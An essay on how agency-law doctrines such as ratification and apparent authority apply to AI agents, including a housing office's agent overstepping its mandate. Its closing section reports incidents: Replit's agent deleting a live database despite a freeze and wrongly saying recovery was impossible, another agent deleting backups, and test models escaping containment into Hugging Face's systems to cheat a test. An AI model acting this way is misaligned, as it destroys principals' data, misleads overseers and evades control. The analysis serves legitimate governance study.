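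In agency law, the first option is ratification, which means approving an unauthorised act afterwards. Under section 4.01 of the *Restatement*, approval gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the *Restatement*'s drafting as its Reporter, calls the doctrine useful but "somewhat ragged", because it must both respect the principal's consent and be fair to outsiders who relied on the agent.

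Whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense is still a key question, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless expects ratification to matter when American courts decide whether a company must answer for its AI agent. The conditions for ratification can also help an office decide what its own after-the-fact approvals should mean.

### What a valid approval requires

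A principal can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, on the principal's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unlawful text-message advertisement. The plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the message, but the court held that they could not have done so, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be.

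The roof letter passes this test because it went out in the housing office's name. The payments agent is harder to classify because it works for the housing office and the finance department. If it changes a family's bank details without permission, the log has to show which department it was working for. Otherwise neither department can tell whether it has the right to approve the change.

The principal must also know the material facts. DeMott adds that an approval has no effect unless it identifies the conduct that the principal accepts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The head of grants would need to know how much the agent promised, what the mandate allowed, and anything unusual about the claim. If an insurer was already paying for the same roof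 and the agent's summary left that out, her approval might not bind the office.

Finally, the principal has to accept the whole transaction. Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification* gives the example of a man who sells coal in someone else's name without permission and breaks the buyer's window while unloading it. If the supposed principal accepts payment for the coal, he must also pay for the window. DeMott explains that approving a contract likewise makes the principal answer for any misrepresentation the agent used to obtain it. An office that approved a cheap repair contract would therefore have to answer for any lie its AI agent had told the builder about rival bids to get it.

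The ban on partial ratification gives less protection when an AI agent makes many small deals, because it applies to each transaction separately. Suppose a building firm's agent exceeds its budget by placing 1,000 separate orders for timber. If 600 turn out to be bargains and 400 do not, the firm could try to ratify the 600 and disown the rest, and the ban would not prevent this.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, since the principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding. American law limits this advantage by letting the outsider withdraw before the principal ratifies, which English law does not allow. German law lets the outsider demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. These rights help the timber sellers only if they know that the agent exceeded its authority, so a firm that discovers this should have to tell them promptly.

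### Approval that comes too late

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994) shows that later approval cannot always validate an unauthorized act. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, lost a case in a federal appeals court on 22 October 1993. It had 90 days to petition the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it filed two days before the deadline. But in such cases the FEC needed permission from the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. He gave it on 26 May 1994, more than 120 days after the deadline.

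The Court dismissed the case. It held that a person can ratify an act only if they could have done it themselves both when the agent did it and at the time of ratification. By May the Solicitor General could no longer file a petition himself, so he could not approve the FEC's. Allowing him to do so would have let him extend a deadline set by Congress. The Court also cited an Arizona ruling against a city council that tried to approve a police officer's dismissal after the officer had sued, and acknowledged a New Jersey decision that went the other way.

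The same problem could arise in the housing office. Suppose the law gave the office one year to demand repayment of a grant and required an officer to authorise each demand. If the agent sent a demand on its own in the eleventh month, an officer who discovered it in the thirteenth could not make it valid. Whoever ratifies an act must also have the power to do it. If only the city council could award more than $10,000, the head of grants could not ratify the promise of a $12,000 roof.

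### Silence and kept benefits

A principal can ratify an act without saying so. Silence alone is usually not enough, even when the principal knows all the facts, but DeMott explains that silence can count as approval if past dealings would lead the outsider to expect an objection. Keeping the benefit of an unauthorised act can also count as approval, unless the principal had a separate right to the benefit or did not know what the agent had done.

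*Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case that DeMott discusses, concerned a separate payment of this kind. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The court held that keeping it did not clearly amount to approval, because the client had signed nothing stating that accepting the money would approve the settlement.

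With computerised accounts, an office can easily keep a benefit without anyone deciding to. If the housing agent demands $500 from a family without the required check and the family pays, the money goes into the city's account and stays there. Once an officer knows about the mistake, keeping the money starts to look like approval. The office should move such payments to a separate account as soon as it learns of the mistake, and return them unless an officer with the necessary power upholds the demand.

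Routine messages can create a similar problem. If a clerk sends the family a standard letter congratulating them on their award for the new roof, and the builder then starts work, the office may be unable to deny that it approved the promise.

### Approving 5,000 actions at once

Suppose the housing agent's mandate expires but, because of a fault, its credentials keep working. Two and a half weeks later, the head of grants finds that the agent has made 5,000 decisions without authority. She can approve them all with one button in the claims system. If she spent an hour reading the log first, she would have 0.72 seconds for each entry.

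A manager who approves a log of decisions without reading it would not know the material facts of each one, so her approval would fail by the Ninth Circuit's standard. But the office could not rely on that to escape decisions it later regretted. Chest of Books warns that a principal may not stay wilfully ignorant, and section 4.06 of the *Restatement* protects only a principal who was unaware of lacking the facts. The manager knows she has not read the log. Mass approval could therefore leave the office bound by its worst decisions while giving it little assurance about the rest.

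She can still learn a good deal about the decisions as a group. They all lack a valid mandate. Under the office's review plan, officers have read the files for the 750 refusals and recoveries and the 250 larger payments, so she can rely on their records for those 1,000 decisions. The officers have also sampled 200 of the 4,000 smaller payments, which leaves 3,800 that nobody has examined.

Disowning those 3,800 payments would mean asking families to return about $3.8 million, most of which they were entitled to. Reviewing each payment would cost $38,000, while at the agent's usual error rate of 1 per cent, about 38 would be wrong, at a total cost of $11,400. Approving them as a batch is reasonable, but the office should limit the effect of that approval.

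The approval should specify which actions it covers. The head of grants could approve "payments of up to $2,000 that the expired mandate would have permitted". A payment for repainting a kitchen would remain unapproved, even if nobody had found it yet. There is some legal support for approving a described class in section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, which lets a principal consent to "transactions of a specified type" that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty. But that section does not deal with ratification, for which DeMott says the law requires more specific consent, so a court might not accept the comparison.

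Describing a class also leaves families unsure whether their own payment is safe. The office could reduce this uncertainty by announcing that it will not reclaim payments from honest applicants after 60 days.

Officers should test the description on a random sample of payments before she signs. If officers notice 60 per cent of faults, finding no other faults in a sample of about 500, at a cost of $5,000, would make her 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of payments had one. She still would not know whether any particular payment outside the sample had a fault, which is another reason to leave unknown exceptions unapproved.

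A batch should never include refusals or demands for repayment that no officer has read. The mandate requires an officer to check these before they take effect. If managers could approve them in bulk afterwards, they could skip the check whenever the queue was long.

These limits would fail if a busy manager described the batch as "all routine payments". The office could test the description on two people who did not write it, as with the mandate.

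### When repeated approval widens the mandate

A principal who repeatedly approves the same excess can enlarge the agent's authority. DeMott notes that under the *Restatement*, a principal's knowing acceptance of similar earlier actions is relevant to actual authority. A principal's inaction can also create apparent authority if it leads outsiders to believe that the principal accepts what the agent does. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the same reasoning to apply to an AI agent whose user has repeatedly let it perform a type of task.

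Suppose the housing agent begins paying to clear blocked gutters, which its mandate does not cover. Officers approve the payments because the work is cheap and useful. After 50 approvals, a local builder could reasonably believe the office pays for gutter clearing. If the office also gives the agent these approved decisions as examples, the agent may pay for more gutter clearing and then start paying for work on garden drains. The payment system would not stop these payments, because each one is below the cap.

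The Supreme Court was less willing to let habit enlarge a public body's powers. The FEC had represented itself before the Court in several earlier cases without challenge, but the majority gave this no weight. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought that two decades of unchallenged practice helped to show what Congress had intended. On the majority's view, years of use would not give the housing office a power that its statute withheld. But repeated approvals could still change what its agent does and what builders expect.

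The office should therefore state that each approval covers only past actions. It could also require the head of grants, after the third approval of the same kind within a 13-week mandate, either to amend the mandate or to have the agent stopped from repeating the action. Three is arbitrary, and for a large group of identical payments she might need to decide after the first batch. But a fixed number is easier to enforce than an instruction to watch for gradual change.

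### Actions that nobody can reverse

Approving an agent's act afterwards means much less when the act can't be undone. If the agent permanently deletes the photographs for 200 closed claims, the head of grants can still approve or condemn the deletion, but her decision affects only who answers for the loss.

DeMott explains that under American law, an agent remains liable to the principal when the principal ratifies an act merely to avoid a loss. French and Belgian law let the principal approve an act while expressly reserving claims against the agent. An AI agent cannot pay compensation, but its supplier might. An office that accepts an action because it has no alternative should therefore record that reason in writing and reserve any claim against the supplier.

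Approving a severe and irreversible act afterwards cannot replace overseeing it. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics called in November 2026 for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is hard to reverse.

### What binds the principal without approval

The family with the new roof might hold the office to its promise even if the head of grants refuses to ratify it. The family would argue that the agent had apparent authority, because the office let it write award letters in the office's name. The office would have a stronger defense if its application form stated prominently that no grant exceeds $10,000.

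A legal text quoted in Alexi's *Contract formation* suggests two reasons for making the principal bear the loss when both the principal and the other party are innocent. The principal was in a better position to investigate the agent, and such losses are a cost of doing business through agents. Both reasons apply to a company that deploys an AI agent, though the first is weaker if a supplier can change the model without notice.

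American courts are much less willing to apply the rule against government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), farmers relied on a local official's mistaken assurance that a federal insurer covered their reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because its regulations excluded the crop. The housing office might have a similar defence against the family. If the office used it, the family would bear the loss from a mistake they could not have prevented. The city should therefore set aside money for people who reasonably rely on its agent's letters.

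In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, without finding that the chatbot had authority. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. As Frankfurt Kurnit recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and the tribunal rejected this. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

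The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned wrong information, while an AI agent can also cause harm through actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment. But the reasoning suggests that if a company was careless in using software, an injured person may not need to prove that the software is legally an agent.

### Selecting and supervising with care

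Section 7.05 of the *Restatement* makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to ask similar questions about AI: how carefully a company chose its supplier, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The firm also expects the standard to rise as good practice becomes established. An office that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch might therefore seem negligent in a few years, even if it seems careful now.

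An employer's liability can go further. Under the *Restatement*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

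On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The statement covers how existing law applies to these agents, according to *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), from the forum through which the four regulators cooperate. Under that law, an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the company that deploys it. The data protection regulator had made the same point three weeks earlier, saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, *AI agents*, 2026).

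The regulators' work is mainly about consumers. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, argues that government needs its own rules for personal agents that use public services, where decisions can have serious consequences and redress is more complicated. If an applicant's agent exaggerated a leak on a claim form, for example, the housing office would have to decide whether to treat the applicant as dishonest. It should first ask what the applicant had told the agent and whether they had seen the form.

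### Faults that only the developer could prevent

Making deployers responsible can leave them paying for faults that only the developer could have prevented. A city that deploys a model can test it first, but cannot retrain it or inspect everything that went into it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

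Contracts can shift some of the cost back to the developer. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the housing office lost about $92,000 before the daily limit stopped the agent. If its contract capped the supplier's liability at $50,000, the city would still lose about $42,000. Frankfurt Kurnit expects suppliers to make human oversight a condition of their contracts. A supplier could then argue that the city's officers should have caught the fault, even if the agent worked too fast for them to catch it. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that no contract releases the deployer from its duties to the public.

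The deployer should compensate the injured person first and then recover the cost from whoever could have prevented the fault. The injured person should not have to work out whether the model, the instructions or the payment software caused the loss. This arrangement is fair to deployers only if they can recover the money. Legislators could stop suppliers from excluding liability for defects that only the suppliers could find or fix. Developers would probably charge more for their models, but they would have a stronger reason to fix defects.

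The law is already moving some responsibility towards developers. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed against a company that supplied software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In Britain, technology companies whose agents arrange loans, payments or investments could fall under financial regulation themselves, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

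### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. He said publicly that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had authorised the agent to write and run code, but he then declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without his permission, so the deletion was outside its authority. But the freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's system did not require anyone to approve the command.

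The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. He tried anyway, and it worked. This matters for ratification because the agent was wrong about a material fact. A manager who believed it might have accepted the loss, or paid someone to rebuild records that were still recoverable. An office should therefore base its account of an incident on system logs and an independent check, not on the agent's own explanation.

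Lemkin objected publicly, so nobody could reasonably have treated his conduct as approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund, which covered what Lemkin had paid Replit but not necessarily the time he had lost. Replit offered the refund voluntarily, so the incident did not establish how much it would have legally owed him.

Both Lemkin and Replit could have done more to prevent the deletion. Lemkin could have kept real records out of an experimental application, but Replit was better placed to protect all its customers at once. It later announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. If Lemkin's customers had suffered a loss, they could reasonably have expected him to compensate them, and he would have had a good argument for recovering much of the cost from Replit.

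Restoring the data also depended on a usable backup. When another agent deleted PocketOS's live database in 2026, it deleted the backups too. Other actions, such as breaking into another company's systems, can't be undone even with a perfect backup. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and entered the internal systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. They were trying to cheat on a test of their abilities. Apparent authority was irrelevant because Hugging Face had not relied on any promise from the models. OpenAI had both developed the models and run the test, so it could not blame a separate supplier.
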